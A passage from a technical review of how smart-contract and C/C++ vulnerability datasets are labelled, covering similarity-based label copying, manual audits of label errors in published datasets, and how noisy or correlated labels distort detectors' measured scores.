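He and colleagues compared compiled bytecode, not source code. They cut each contract's instructions into blocks at the points where the program can jump or stop, and turned each block into one of 64 characters. The resulting string is the contract's fingerprint. The similarity of two contracts is

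score = (1 − *d* / *L*) × 100

where *d* is the number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one fingerprint into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer fingerprint.

Unlike SmartEmbed's embedding, the fingerprint depends on instruction order, so moving the line in `withdraw` would probably change a few of its characters. But the score covers the whole contract, so if the repair changed three blocks out of 100, the faulty and repaired contracts would still score 97.

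The researchers counted two contracts as similar if they scored 70 or more. In the published version of the paper, He and colleagues tested this threshold by reading the source code of 1,100 pairs. Of the pairs that scored 70 or more, 97.5% were clones, and the method found 88% of the clones in the sample. Among all the distinct user-created contracts, there were 472,663 similar pairs, involving 47,242 contracts.

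### What copying a label would achieve

The team then ran a scanner from the security firm PeckShield on every distinct contract. It looks for seven kinds of flaw, including reentrancy and overflow. Comparing its results within each pair gives this table:

| Scanner's result for the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither contract is vulnerable | 206,671 | 43.7% |
| Only one is vulnerable | 149,514 | 31.6% |
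| Both are, with the same types and number of flaws | 46,181 | 9.8% |
| Both are, with some overlap in their flaws | 60,016 | 12.7% |
| Both are, with no overlap | 10,281 | 2.2% |

The paper emphasises that roughly 9.7% of similar pairs have exactly the same vulnerabilities. This figure is low partly because the total includes pairs with no flaws. Someone making labels needs to know how often a contract that resembles a vulnerable one is itself vulnerable, which this figure doesn't measure.

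Suppose a researcher copies each vulnerable contract's label to every similar contract. The 116,478 similar pairs in which both contracts are vulnerable would each produce two copied labels, one in each direction, and the 149,514 pairs in which only one is vulnerable would each produce one. The total is 382,470 copied labels.

- In 232,956 cases (61%), the contract that receives the label is vulnerable.
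- In 212,394 cases (56%), it also shares a flaw with the seed.
- In 92,362 cases (24%), it has exactly the same types and number of flaws.

By the same method of counting, a contract that resembles one without a flaw is vulnerable 27% of the time, so resemblance to a vulnerable contract more than doubles the chance of a flaw. It's still a poor basis for a label, because about four in ten positive labels would be wrong, even though nearly all the pairs are genuine clones.

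Labels copied between contracts by the same author match a flaw in 62% of cases, against 55% for contracts by different authors. Different authors created about 96% of the pairs in which only one contract is vulnerable, and He and colleagues suggest that people who copied the code had noticed the flaw and fixed it. But different authors created 92% of all the similar pairs, so this is weak evidence of repair. The copier may instead have introduced the flaw, as the paper acknowledges, or the scanner may have been wrong about one of the two contracts.

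### How far to trust the 56%

The scanner's accuracy is the biggest uncertainty, because He and colleagues do not report it. Random errors would make the transfer rate look too low. If the scanner missed one flaw in five at random, even contracts with identical flaws would appear to match only 80% of the time. Systematic errors would make the rate look too high. If the scanner wrongly flags a common template, it will probably flag the copies too, and each pair of copies will count as a match. The true rate could therefore be above or below 56%. The table also compares types of flaw, so two unrelated overflow bugs in different functions can count as shared.

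Large families of contracts dominate the result. The average contract in these pairs has 20 similar partners, and a contract with many partners counts many times. The largest family contains 3,338 distinct token contracts, which form 5.6 million possible pairs, more than ten times the number of similar pairs in the whole dataset. Most pairs in this family are therefore not similar enough to count, and only a chain of intermediate contracts connects them. Labelling whole families, or using newly labelled contracts as seeds, would copy labels between contracts that fail the similarity test.

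An embedding might do better or worse than a bytecode fingerprint. The data are also old. Solidity has checked for overflow by default since version 0.8. Sannini and colleagues collected contracts active in 2024 or later, and 82% of them use that version. The transfer rate for today's mix of flaws could therefore be quite different.

Copying labels to exact duplicates is safer than copying them to similar code. He et al. also did this, which raised the number of user-created contracts labelled vulnerable from about 25,000 to more than 1.2 million. (Their introduction gives much lower totals, 20,346 and 205,010, and they do not explain the difference.) But the comparison ignored constants, so these duplicates may differ in them. One group is 544,834 copies of a proxy. Two identical proxies can forward calls to different code, so a flaw in the code behind one may be absent from the code behind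 the other.

### A copied game and a missing check

Fomo3D was a gambling game that had more than 10,000 daily players at its peak in 2018, and many developers copied its code. The game's "airdrop", a prize draw, had a flaw that let attackers predict its random numbers. He et al. found 253 distinct contracts in the Fomo3D family, of which 213 (84%) had the same flaw. One imitator, LastWinner, lost more than 5,000 ether in four days.

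A copy that the paper reproduces makes the reason for the high rate fairly clear. Its developer changed the name, the token symbol, the timers and the addresses of helper contracts to make it look like a new game, but left the prize draw unchanged. Somebody who wants a quick imitation has no reason to rewrite a part that seems to work.

The paper's other example is much less favourable to similarity labelling. SafeMath is a library for arithmetic that older Solidity contracts often used. With the names changed, its addition function looks like this:

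```
function plus(uint x, uint y) internal pure returns (uint total) {
    total = x + y;
    require(total >= x);
}
```

The `require` line cancels the transaction if the sum is smaller than `x`, which means it has overflowed. Without that line, the contract may have an overflow flaw. He and colleagues deleted it from a small test contract, and the similarity between the two versions was 88, above their threshold of 70. The pair would also pass a threshold of 80, at which every match in their manual test was a true clone.

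The score fell to 88 only because the contract was short. In a contract ten times as long, the same deletion would lower it only to about 99. A researcher who used the unsafe version as a seed would then label almost every correct copy of the contract as vulnerable.

### Snippets from question-and-answer sites

Developers also copy code from websites such as Stack Overflow. Weiss, Ferreira Torres and Wendland (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Copying-and-Pasting Vulnerable Solidity Code Snippets…*, collected 18,660 distinct snippets, and their checker, CCC, flagged 4,596 as vulnerable. They then searched 323,328 deployed contracts for clones of the flagged snippets, using fingerprints of the source code and a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. After they discarded duplicates and contracts older than the matching snippet, 24,451 contracts containing clones remained.

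Weiss and colleagues then ran CCC on each contract to look for the flaw it had reported in the snippet, rather than assuming that the clones were vulnerable. The analysis finished for 21,047 contracts and found the flaw in 17,852 of them, or 85%. This is much higher than the rate in He and colleagues' data, perhaps because the threshold was stricter and the comparison concerned one specific piece of code. But the study used CCC to check both the snippet and the contract, so any mistake CCC makes about a piece of code is likely to recur in the clone.

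The researchers therefore reviewed 100 of the flagged contracts by hand:

| Match and snippet | Contract vulnerable | Contract not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| True clone of a vulnerable snippet | 48 | 3 |
| True clone of a harmless snippet | 1 | 22 |
| False clone, vulnerable snippet | 15 | 3 |
| False clone, harmless snippet | 1 | 7 |

When the snippet was truly vulnerable and the contract was a true clone, the contract was vulnerable in 48 of 51 cases. This overstates how well labels transfer, because CCC had already removed the contracts in which it no longer found the flaw. The second row covers the 23 true clones whose snippet CCC had wrongly flagged, and 22 of those contracts were harmless. Incorrect labels therefore transferred about as often as correct ones, which supports the earlier point that a mislabelled seed does more damage than an ordinary mislabelled function.

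Of the 100 contracts, 65 had a vulnerability of the reported type. Weiss and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this, because the sample is small and they spread it as evenly as they could across categories of flaw. Some of the errors arose from context. In two cases, CCC reported an overflow in a contract compiled with Solidity 0.8 or later, where the compiler's check prevents it. The correct label for a line of source code can therefore depend on the compiler.

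The paper also gives the fingerprints of two small contracts that differ mainly in one check. Anyone can withdraw money from the first, while the second has a `require` line that lets only the owner do so. The published formula gives the faulty contract a similarity of about 0.85 to the safe one. That is below the strict threshold of the main study but above 0.7, the threshold that worked best in the researchers' tests of clone detection. The two withdrawal functions on their own score 0.55. Comparing smaller units makes a missing check easier to notice because less identical code surrounds it.

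### Functions that do the same job

Sannini and colleagues looked for type IV clones. They reasoned that functions that do the same job should have similar comments, so they searched for pairs whose comments scored above 0.8 for similarity but whose code scored 0.8 or less on SmartEmbed. They found 2.74 million candidate pairs. Two reviewers checked a sample of 385 and confirmed 59% of the sample as clones.

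The reviewers confirmed 84% of the 266 pairs whose functions had the same name, but only five of the other 119. Some of the rejected pairs did opposite things, such as `increaseAllowance` and `decreaseAllowance`, whose comments differ by a single word. For functions without comments, the researchers had a language model write summaries and compared those instead. Of the 109 pairs found this way, all with matching names, 82 were semantic clones.

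Even confirming that two functions are clones is weak evidence that they are equally safe. The reviewers' definition of a semantic clone allows one function to have safety checks that the other lacks, and in 10% of the confirmed pairs an added check was the only difference they recorded. The paper's opening example has two `transfer` functions that deduct an amount from the sender's balance and pay it to somebody else. One checks that the payment succeeded, but the other ignores the result, so the sender loses the money if the payment fails. A perfect detector of type IV clones would match these two functions, but copying a label from either to the other would be wrong.

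### Two thousand copies of `withdraw`

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) present SmartDetector in *I Know Who Clones Your Code*. The tool compares functions one statement at a time and reports which lines match. They used it to sort 347,418 Ethereum functions into groups of similar code. Two of the five most copied templates are vulnerable. One is an `auction` function that an attacker can block, with 2,083 copies. The other is a `withdraw` function with a reentrancy flaw, with 2,022 copies.

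Some of the 2,022 copies of `withdraw` could well be repaired versions. Liu and colleagues do not report testing the copies for the flaw, and they note that SmartDetector does not itself identify vulnerabilities. It compares every statement in one function with every statement in the other and adds up the results. It ignores the order of statements by design, so that plagiarists cannot escape detection by shuffling lines. The repaired `withdraw` contains the same statements as the faulty one in a different order, so by this formula it would score exactly as high as an identical copy.

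The line-by-line report is more useful for labelling than the overall score. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the BEC token, whose value collapsed in 2018 after attackers exploited an unchecked multiplication. A copied function has new names and a noticeably different structure, but the report identifies the line that corresponds to the faulty multiplication, so a reviewer can check it directly.

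In their tests, when SmartEmbed only had to recognise clones, its precision was 60% on the largest set of function pairs and 96% on a smaller one. Precision measured on one collection of contracts is therefore a poor guide to label quality in another.

### Which flaws survive copying

Weiss and colleagues provide the best comparison of different flaws using an embedding. They ran SmartEmbed, at a threshold of 0.9, on 379 honeypots that use nine kinds of trick, and checked whether matched contracts used the same trick. Precision was 95% overall, but one kind of trick supplied most of the matches, and without it precision was 86%. For "uninitialised struct", 2 of 412 matches were wrong, compared with 108 of 274 for "hidden transfer". Weiss and colleagues' own clone detector made no errors on hidden transfers, so SmartEmbed's errors there probably come from how it represents the code rather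 than from the trick itself. Every contract in this test was a honeypot, so the figures don't cover the harmless lookalikes that a labeller would meet in practice.

Similar code seems to be good evidence of a shared vulnerability when the flaw is a distinctive piece of code that people copy whole and have no reason to edit. Examples include the Fomo3D prize draw and the `_airdrop` function shared by FFIST and Utopia. Cao and colleagues explain that one line of `_airdrop` overwrites the balance of an address with a tiny amount. The same pattern appears in the software that runs blockchains, where *BlockScope* (2022) found 101 vulnerabilities from Bitcoin and Ethereum in 13 projects that had reused their code. Even for these flaws, a label based on similarity can be wrong, as it would be for 40 of the 253 Fomo3D-like games.

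Similarity is poor evidence of a shared vulnerability when a small edit separates safe code from unsafe code, or when the flaw depends on something outside the compared code, such as the compiler version or the contract behind a proxy. Flaws that a small edit can introduce or fix include missing overflow checks, missing owner checks, ignored payment results, and reentrancy when the repair only moves a line. The table in He and colleagues does not separate the seven kinds of flaw, so this division is based on individual cases and on how the methods work, not on measured transfer rates for each kind.

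For some of the difficult flaws, a labeller could use similarity to find candidates and then apply a specific test. In the SafeMath example, it would be enough to check whether the `require` line is present and which compiler version built the contract.

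## Audits: how many labels in existing datasets are wrong

Similarity labels have to be compared with labels made in other ways, which are often wrong too. Several teams have reread samples of code from published datasets and counted the wrong labels. In the worst dataset, 71% of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. Even among contracts that earlier researchers claimed to have labelled by hand, reviewers overturned about one label in five. The results depend a good deal on what the reviewers accept as a correct label.

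### Re-reading labels for C and C++

The older audits cover ordinary software. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined four datasets of C and C++ functions, whose makers had found their vulnerable examples in different ways:

- Big-Vul: public vulnerability reports, traced to the commits that fixed the flaws.
- Devign: commits with security-related words in their messages, which people then filtered.
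- D2A: static analyser warnings that disappeared after a bug fix.
- Juliet: artificial programs written to contain known flaws.

Two reviewers independently read 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset. They checked only whether the code was related to the flaw behind the label, not whether anyone could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Even so, they found 20% of the labels wrong in Devign, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A. They found no errors in Juliet.

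All of D2A's errors came from unreliable warnings or commits that were not security fixes. Over 97% of its warnings belonged to the analyser's least reliable class, and a commit could count as a security fix because its message contained the word "memory". In Big-Vul, nearly half the errors came from tracing a report to the wrong commit, mostly for the Chromium browser. In Devign, the most common cause of errors was an unrelated change, such as tidying, in the same commit as the fix.

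Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) repeated the audit in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, using 100 functions each from Devign, Big-Vul and the newer DiverseVul (2023). Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on it.

| Dataset | Correct according to Croft and colleagues | Correct according to Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | not checked | 65% |
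| D2A | 29% | not checked |

The gap for Devign is too large to be chance. Risse and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that the earlier reviewers could accept a label if the function merely called a vulnerable one, while the later reviewers required the function itself to contain the flaw. The other is that the earlier audit included safe labels, which are more often right, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only vulnerable ones.

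Badly chosen commits caused 27 of the 50 errors in the Devign sample, but only one of 35 in DiverseVul, a newer dataset that also draws on sources such as CVE records. Choosing better commits does not prevent the most common error in DiverseVul (23 of 35), which is labelling functions that changed only because of a repair elsewhere. For example, if a repair adds a buffer-size parameter to one function, every function that calls it must change too, and all of them get the label "vulnerable".

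### What the errors did to a detector

Croft and colleagues also measured how these problems affect LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had re-read. The original labels marked all of these functions as vulnerable, so every alarm counted as correct and precision was 100%. With the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for Big-Vul and 80% for D2A.

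That leaves precisions of about 71%, 50% and 20%. Flagging functions from the same samples at random would have given about 80%, 54% and 29%, the shares of correct labels. LineVul had learned to predict the labels, including the mistakes, and these small samples show no sign that it could tell truly vulnerable functions from mislabelled ones.

Duplicates caused a different problem, because a detector can score well by memorising if test functions have near-copies in the training data. Croft and colleagues counted a function as a duplicate if it was a type I, II or III clone of another function with the same label. Their abstract puts the share of duplicates at 17–99%, but their measurements imply 10% for Devign, 17% for Big-Vul, 84% for Juliet and 98% for D2A. Each distinct function in D2A had 57 duplicates on average, partly because the same function was added again for every line the analyser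 flagged.

| Dataset | Recall with duplicates | Recall without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 77% | 76% |
| Devign | 43% | 40% |
| Juliet | 95% | 80% |
| D2A | 63% | 5% |

A dataset labelled by similarity is especially likely to have similar code in its training and test sets, because its vulnerable entries were included for resembling a seed. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random, many test items will closely resemble training items. Keeping all matches of one seed on the same side of the split would help.

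The audit also found exact copies with opposite labels, which affected 47% of D2A and 25% of Juliet. LineVul identified no vulnerable functions when trained on D2A as published. Its recall rose to 60% after the researchers removed the contradictory entries, though most of that was probably memorization, since the dataset still contained duplicates.

Similarity labelling would remove most such contradictions, because it gives identical code the same label. The dataset would look cleaner but would not necessarily be more accurate. Some of the contradictions in Juliet are legitimate, because the same helper function, which writes to a buffer without checking its size, appears in both vulnerable and safe programs, and only some programs pass it dangerous values.

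### Whether a function can be judged alone

Risse and colleagues also examined the role of context. They found that a reader could not recognise the flaw from the function alone in any of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable. (Ristea and colleagues cite this manual review.) One of their examples divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function.

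They then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. Many C functions will crash if the caller passes a null pointer, so this result is less striking than it sounds. It does show that whether a function is safe often depends on the rest of the program.

If the functions contain too little information, the high scores of published detectors need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurred. Its F1 was 86% on Big-Vul (the best published detector had 96%), 62% on Devign (against 68%) and only 11% on DiverseVul (against 48%). Word counts cannot distinguish the faulty `withdraw` from the repaired one, so Big-Vul presumably contains few such pairs.

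The figure of 151 out of 151 probably does not carry over to Solidity, which the study did not cover. Between 40% and 47% of the C and C++ cases depended on arguments passed by other code. In a deployed contract, an attacker can call any public function directly and choose the arguments, so the missing caller matters less. Other context still matters, including inherited code, the compiler version and other functions that use the same balances.

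### Contradictory labels for reentrancy

The Consolidated Ground Truth, a dataset of smart contracts, merges 13 earlier collections. Merging them revealed that different publications had often given the same contract different labels. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and colleagues, 2026) describes these contradictions and also reports that no one had manually checked many of the entries in supposedly hand-checked datasets.

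Some of the contradictions arise because researchers do not agree on what reentrancy is. Ressi and colleagues compared the rules inside the main tools and found them incompatible:

- Solhint flags any change to stored data after an outside call.
- Mythril also requires that the call pass on more than 2,300 units of gas (the fee that pays for computation), because with less the recipient cannot call back.
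- Slither has five variants of the rule, some of which count writing a log entry after the call.
- ConFuzzius runs the contract and flags it only if it observes a particular sequence of reads, calls and writes.

A contract that pays somebody and then writes a log entry could therefore be reentrant according to Slither and safe according to Solhint.

To get consistent labels, the team adopted a definition based on results. Let σₙ be the state of the contract (its stored data and its money) after *n* calls nested inside one another, and σ′ₙ its state after the same *n* calls made one after another. The contract is vulnerable if the two can differ:

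σₙ ≠ σ′ₙ

If a contract with the faulty `withdraw` holds 10 ether, one of which belongs to the attacker, two nested calls each pay out one ether and leave 8. Two separate calls leave 9, because the attacker's balance is zero by the second call. The contract is vulnerable because the results differ. With the repaired version, nested and separate calls both leave 9. Unlike an embedding, this test easily separates the two versions, but someone has to work through the code.

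Three of the researchers applied the procedure to 145 contracts labelled reentrant in earlier datasets, supposedly by hand. They relabelled 28 (19%) as safe. They also read a sample of contracts that at least four out of five tools had marked safe, and found that five (less than 2%) were reentrant.

The paper's text gives a final benchmark of 432 contracts, 122 reentrant and 314 safe, but these add up to 436. A table in the paper gives 120 and 312, which add up correctly. The text's figures are based on 145 and 291 starting contracts, and the table's on 145 and 287. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions, but anyone using the benchmark should count the files.

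The researchers used language models to help check the labels. Whenever a model disagreed with the current label, they read its explanation, and this led them to find nine of their own mistakes. It also makes the evaluation mildly circular. One of the models, o3-mini, later achieved the best F1 on the benchmark, 96%, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's role in the labelling may have helped.

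### Re-reading the ZEUS labels

The makers of ZEUS, a tool for verifying smart contracts, published its verdicts on 1,524 contracts and claimed it had missed no flaws. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* reviewed the 538 contracts whose source code its reviewers could obtain. They judged 49 of the 231 contracts labelled safe (21%) to be vulnerable. Their totals also imply that about 45 of the 307 labelled unsafe (15%) had no vulnerability.

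The most common type of missed flaw was an unchecked payment, which accounts for 29 of the 47 that the paper lists by type. Its example is this function:

```
function flush() onlyowner {
    owner.send(this.balance);
}
```

In Solidity, `send` returns `false` if the payment fails, and this function ignores the result, which is a vulnerability under the reviewers' guidelines. But only the owner can call `flush`, the money goes to the owner, and a failed payment leaves it in the contract for another attempt, so it's hard to see who would lose anything. If many of the 29 are like this, a fair part of the 21% comes from a stricter definition, not from mistakes by ZEUS.

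The same reviewers confirmed every vulnerability label they re-checked in the curated set that comes with SmartBugs. Those contracts are short, and many exist to illustrate a single flaw. Hand labels seem very reliable for such code and less reliable for real contracts.

### SCBench

Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, assembled SCBench from academic datasets and security firms' audit reports. It contains 653 real contracts, 378 vulnerable and 275 safe, and covers three kinds of flaw: reentrancy, arithmetic errors, and functions that let an unauthorized user destroy the contract. The researchers adopted their sources' labels, then inspected the code and searched transaction records for signs of real attacks. They do not report how many labels they corrected, so SCBench provides no error rate for its sources.

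They checked for reentrancy by looking at whether a function sends money with `call` before it updates its records. Under the definition Ressi and colleagues use, such a function is safe if a lock blocks the second call. A locked contract could therefore have different labels in the two benchmarks, even though people checked both.

SCBench also gives some idea of how well a single tool would label contracts. On the reentrancy contracts, Slither missed about 1% of the vulnerable ones and flagged 18% of the safe ones. About half of the contracts in the test are reentrant, which makes these error rates look tolerable. If only one contract in a hundred were reentrant, the same rates would make about 95% of Slither's alarms false. Someone who labels a large collection of deployed contracts with one tool faces a proportion much closer to one in a hundred than to half.

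### One vote or two

Researchers who combine several tools must decide how many have to agree. *An Automated Vulnerability Detection Framework for Smart Contracts* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes of three tools to label the same code twice, once by majority and once by union, in which one vote is enough. The majority rule reportedly gives 42,964 vulnerable contracts and the union rule 127,277. If those counts are right, only one tool flagged two thirds of the contracts in the larger set.

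Adding tools makes the union rule worse. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* cites an earlier experiment in which nine tools between them flagged 97% of about 47,000 contracts. A dataset labelled that way would have almost no examples labelled safe.

ScrawlD accepts a flaw in its 6,780 contracts only if a majority of tools report the same flaw at the same place, which also prevents tools from counting as agreed when they have found different things. But a majority vote can discard many real flaws. Ressi and colleagues give two figures for how many of their 122 reentrant contracts at least six tools flagged, 78 in one passage and 38 in another. A six-vote rule would miss 36% of these contracts by the first figure and 69% by the second.

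The reviewers who re-read ZEUS provided a fairly direct test of a two-vote rule. For their dataset, they first selected contracts in which at least two tools had reported the same type of flaw. They then read 1,501 of these without looking at the tools' output and found no vulnerability at all in 418, or 28%.

The result for reentrancy is much worse. Two tools had agreed on it in 570 of the 2,737 contracts in the pool. At that rate, about 310 of the 1,501 contracts that the reviewers read would have had this label. But the reviewers marked only 91 cases of reentrancy in their whole dataset, which also includes the contracts from ZEUS and SmartBugs. So at most about 30% of the two-tool labels for reentrancy can have been right by the reviewers' standard.

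### Labels from a script

The CVE catalogue is a natural source of labels because its entries look official. di Angelo and Salzer (2026), in *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, collected the 568 entries about smart contracts that they could find up to July 2026. One company filed 401 of them in 2018, all for integer overflow, apparently by running a script that searched contracts for vulnerable snippets. The organisation that assigns CVE numbers checks the form of a report but does not confirm that the flaw exists.

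This is the closest any of these datasets comes to similarity labelling. Such a script can miss a check elsewhere in the contract, just as a search for clones of a seed can. The resulting labels have been in use for years. VeriSmart, a benchmark for program analysis, contains 487 contracts from CVE entries, and a later benchmark for automatic repair reuses 200 of them.

di Angelo and Salzer checked whether each entry matched the code it referred to. Of the 542 entries about deployed contracts, 497 matched and 45 did not, and 42 of the mismatches came from the company's batch. They marked eight claims as refuted, six of them among the matched entries, for reasons such as the "vulnerable" function being commented out. It would be a mistake to read this as an error rate of eight in 568. They set out to link claims to code, not to test the claims, and marked only the obviously wrong ones. Nobody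 in this study tried to find out how many of the company's 401 overflows are real.

### How similarity labels compare

None of these audits sampled a dataset labelled by embedding similarity. The nearest evidence comes from checks of the matches found by detectors such as SmartEmbed and VulCoCo. Those results appear below next to the audits, with the standard the reviewers applied.

| Source of the label | Sample | Correct | What counted as correct |
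|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand labels for reentrancy | 145 | 81% | The contract is reentrant |
| Agreement of at least two tools | 1,501 | at most 72% | The contract has some flaw |
| Fixing commits (three C and C++ datasets) | 300 | 50% | The function is the source of the flaw |
| Language model reading audit reports (FORGE) | 96 | 92% | The finding matches the report |
| SmartEmbed at a threshold of 0.90 | 1,311 | 89% | The statement is a clone of a known bug |
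| VulCoCo | 225 | 56% | The function still has the original flaw |

The two highest figures come from the most lenient standards. FORGE also missed about a quarter of the findings in the reports, so code it didn't label may still be vulnerable. Still, an auditor has examined each contract it labels, which is a considerable advantage over inferring the label from a different contract.

Among the rows where reviewers checked for the specific flaw, VulCoCo's matches were about as accurate as labels from fixing commits and clearly less accurate than hand labels. By this rough comparison, similarity labelling produces positive labels about as accurate as those in datasets that researchers have used for years. Those datasets are not very accurate themselves, but it would be unfair to treat similarity labelling as uniquely bad.

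Disagreement between human reviewers limits how precise any of these figures can be. The two researchers who re-read the C and C++ functions initially agreed on 82% of them and settled the rest by discussion. An audit result of 95% accuracy for similarity labels would imply more certainty than these two experienced readers' initial agreement supports.

The two labelling methods also produce different types of error. Commit-based labelling mislabels functions that happened to change at the same time as the flawed one, and these need not resemble it. Similarity labelling mislabels code that closely resembles a real flaw, such as the repaired `withdraw`. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels could therefore affect a classifier quite differently.

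A direct audit of similarity labels would not take long. The reviewers who built the 2,182-contract dataset estimate that they needed about five minutes per contract. At that rate, two people could each read 400 similarity-labelled contracts in about 33 hours, enough to measure the error rate to within five percentage points. They should report the matches just above the threshold separately, because most of SmartEmbed's errors were there. They should also include some contracts just below the threshold to check for vulnerable contracts that were not labelled.

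## Theory: how wrong labels change a classifier's score

Wrong labels like those in the audits distort a classifier's score by an amount that depends partly on how common vulnerable code is, but mostly on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes as the labels. When the mistakes are unrelated, a good classifier usually looks worse than it is, but a mediocre classifier that repeats the labels' mistakes can look perfect.

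### Unrelated mistakes

The labeller is whatever produces the labels, whether a person, a static analyser or a similarity search. Five numbers describe the test:

- π, the prevalence: the share of the code that is truly vulnerable
- *a*, the labeller's recall: the share of vulnerable code that it labels vulnerable
- *b*, the labeller's false-positive rate: the share of safe code that it labels vulnerable
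- *r* and *f*, the same two rates for the classifier

Many papers report specificity, the share of safe code that a labeller or classifier clears, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

Assume for now that the errors are independent. This means that the vulnerable functions the labeller misses are no harder for the classifier than other vulnerable functions, and likewise for safe ones. Then, as shares of all the code,

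labelled vulnerable: *L* = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*

flagged by the classifier: *C* = π*r* + (1 − π)*f*

both: *B* = π*ar* + (1 − π)*bf*

Someone who trusts the labels treats *B* as the true positives and calculates

apparent precision = *B* / *C*

apparent recall = *B* / *L*

apparent F1 = 2*B* / (*C* + *L*)

The last term of *B* is safe code that the labeller and the classifier both wrongly mark. It counts in the classifier's favour.

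Suppose that 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and that the labeller correctly labels 80% of the vulnerable functions and 95% of the safe ones. It labels 125 functions vulnerable, 80 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect detector flags all 100 vulnerable functions, but only 80 of them are labelled vulnerable. Measured against these labels, its precision is 80%, its recall is 80/125, or 64%, and its F1 is 0.71 instead of 1.00.

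A detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity flags 90 vulnerable functions and 45 safe ones, for a true F1 of 0.77. On average, only 74.25 of those 135 functions are labelled vulnerable, so its apparent F1 is 0.57.

A perfect detector's apparent F1 equals the labeller's true F1, because the detector's apparent precision is the labeller's recall and its apparent recall is the labeller's precision. This holds for any set of labels and doesn't assume independence. In the test on 40 contracts, SmartEmbed's matches had an F1 of 81% at a threshold of 0.90 and 44% at 0.85. If those matches had been the labels, a perfect detector would have had the same F1 scores.

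The similarity threshold also determines which score the wrong labels lower. If the threshold is strict enough that no safe code is labelled vulnerable, *b* is zero. Apparent recall is then correct, as long as the errors are independent, and apparent precision is the true precision multiplied by *a*. A loose threshold mostly lowers apparent recall, because the detector seems to miss the safe functions that the labeller marked as vulnerable by mistake.

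### Rare flaws make it worse

Slither's error rates on reentrancy already showed that most of a tool's alarms can be false when flaws are rare. For the labeller with 80% recall and 95% specificity, the figures are:

| Share of code that is vulnerable | Share of positive labels that are correct | Apparent F1 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 |

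Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of wrong labels on medical image classifiers when a language model extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. At a prevalence of 10%, if the labeller catches every case but correctly labels only 90% of healthy patients (90% specificity), a perfect diagnostic model appears to have a recall of about 53%. (The abstract attributes that figure to a specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.) When 90% of patients are ill, the main distortion comes from cases the labeller misses, which lower the model's apparent specificity.

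Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had real data with which to check the effect. They took a program that finds economic announcements by looking for sudden moves in US stock futures, and compared its finds with the official dates. They ran the program on three sets of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Share of detected events that were false |
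|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

The program's precision on the third set was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, which gives label precision as π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*b*), predicted 17.7%. Averaging the program's precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5%.

When almost all the code in a test set is vulnerable, even a labeller with a very high false-positive rate will have high precision. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better from one collection to another, though they can also change if the code is different.

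### Shared mistakes

The labeller's errors are probably not independent of the classifier's when both look at the same features of the code. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated both independent and correlated errors. Independent errors in the labels usually lowered a classifier's scores, while strongly correlated errors raised them.

To allow for this, the formula for *B* needs two more terms:

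*B* = π(*ar* + *c*₁) + (1 − π)(*bf* + *c*₀)

Here *c*₁ is the covariance between label and verdict among vulnerable functions. It is positive if the labeller and the classifier tend to flag the same ones. *c*₀ is the same covariance among safe functions, and it is positive if the two tend to wrongly flag the same ones.

Even a moderate correlation between two tests' errors can make one look much better when it is scored against the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test catches half of the patients with typhoid and raises no false alarms. A new test with a true recall of 80% also has a measured recall of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid, the new test's measured recall rises to 96%.

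The good detector from the earlier example has a true F1 of 0.77, but its measured score can range from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on how much its errors overlap with the labeller's. With the least possible overlap, 70 of its flags match the labels, compared with 125 at the most. The error rates of the labeller and the detector are not enough to predict where in that range the score will fall without knowing the overlap.

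The extreme case is a classifier that simply reproduces the labeller's verdicts:

| Classifier | True F1 | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 90% recall, 95% specificity, independent errors | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Copy of the labeller | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The worst of the three comes first. This is circular evaluation in its pure form.

Complete copying is unnecessary. Suppose a classifier repeats the label on a share *s* of the functions and judges the others independently, with the same error rates as the labeller. Its true F1 is 0.71 whatever the value of *s*, but

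apparent F1 = 0.53 + 0.47*s*

It overtakes the good detector once it copies 9% of the labels, and the perfect detector at 39%.

In one simulation, Foody tested a classifier that was no more accurate than a coin toss. He scored it against labels that were 70% correct, with all the label errors on items that the classifier also got wrong. The classifier agreed with the labels on 80% of items.

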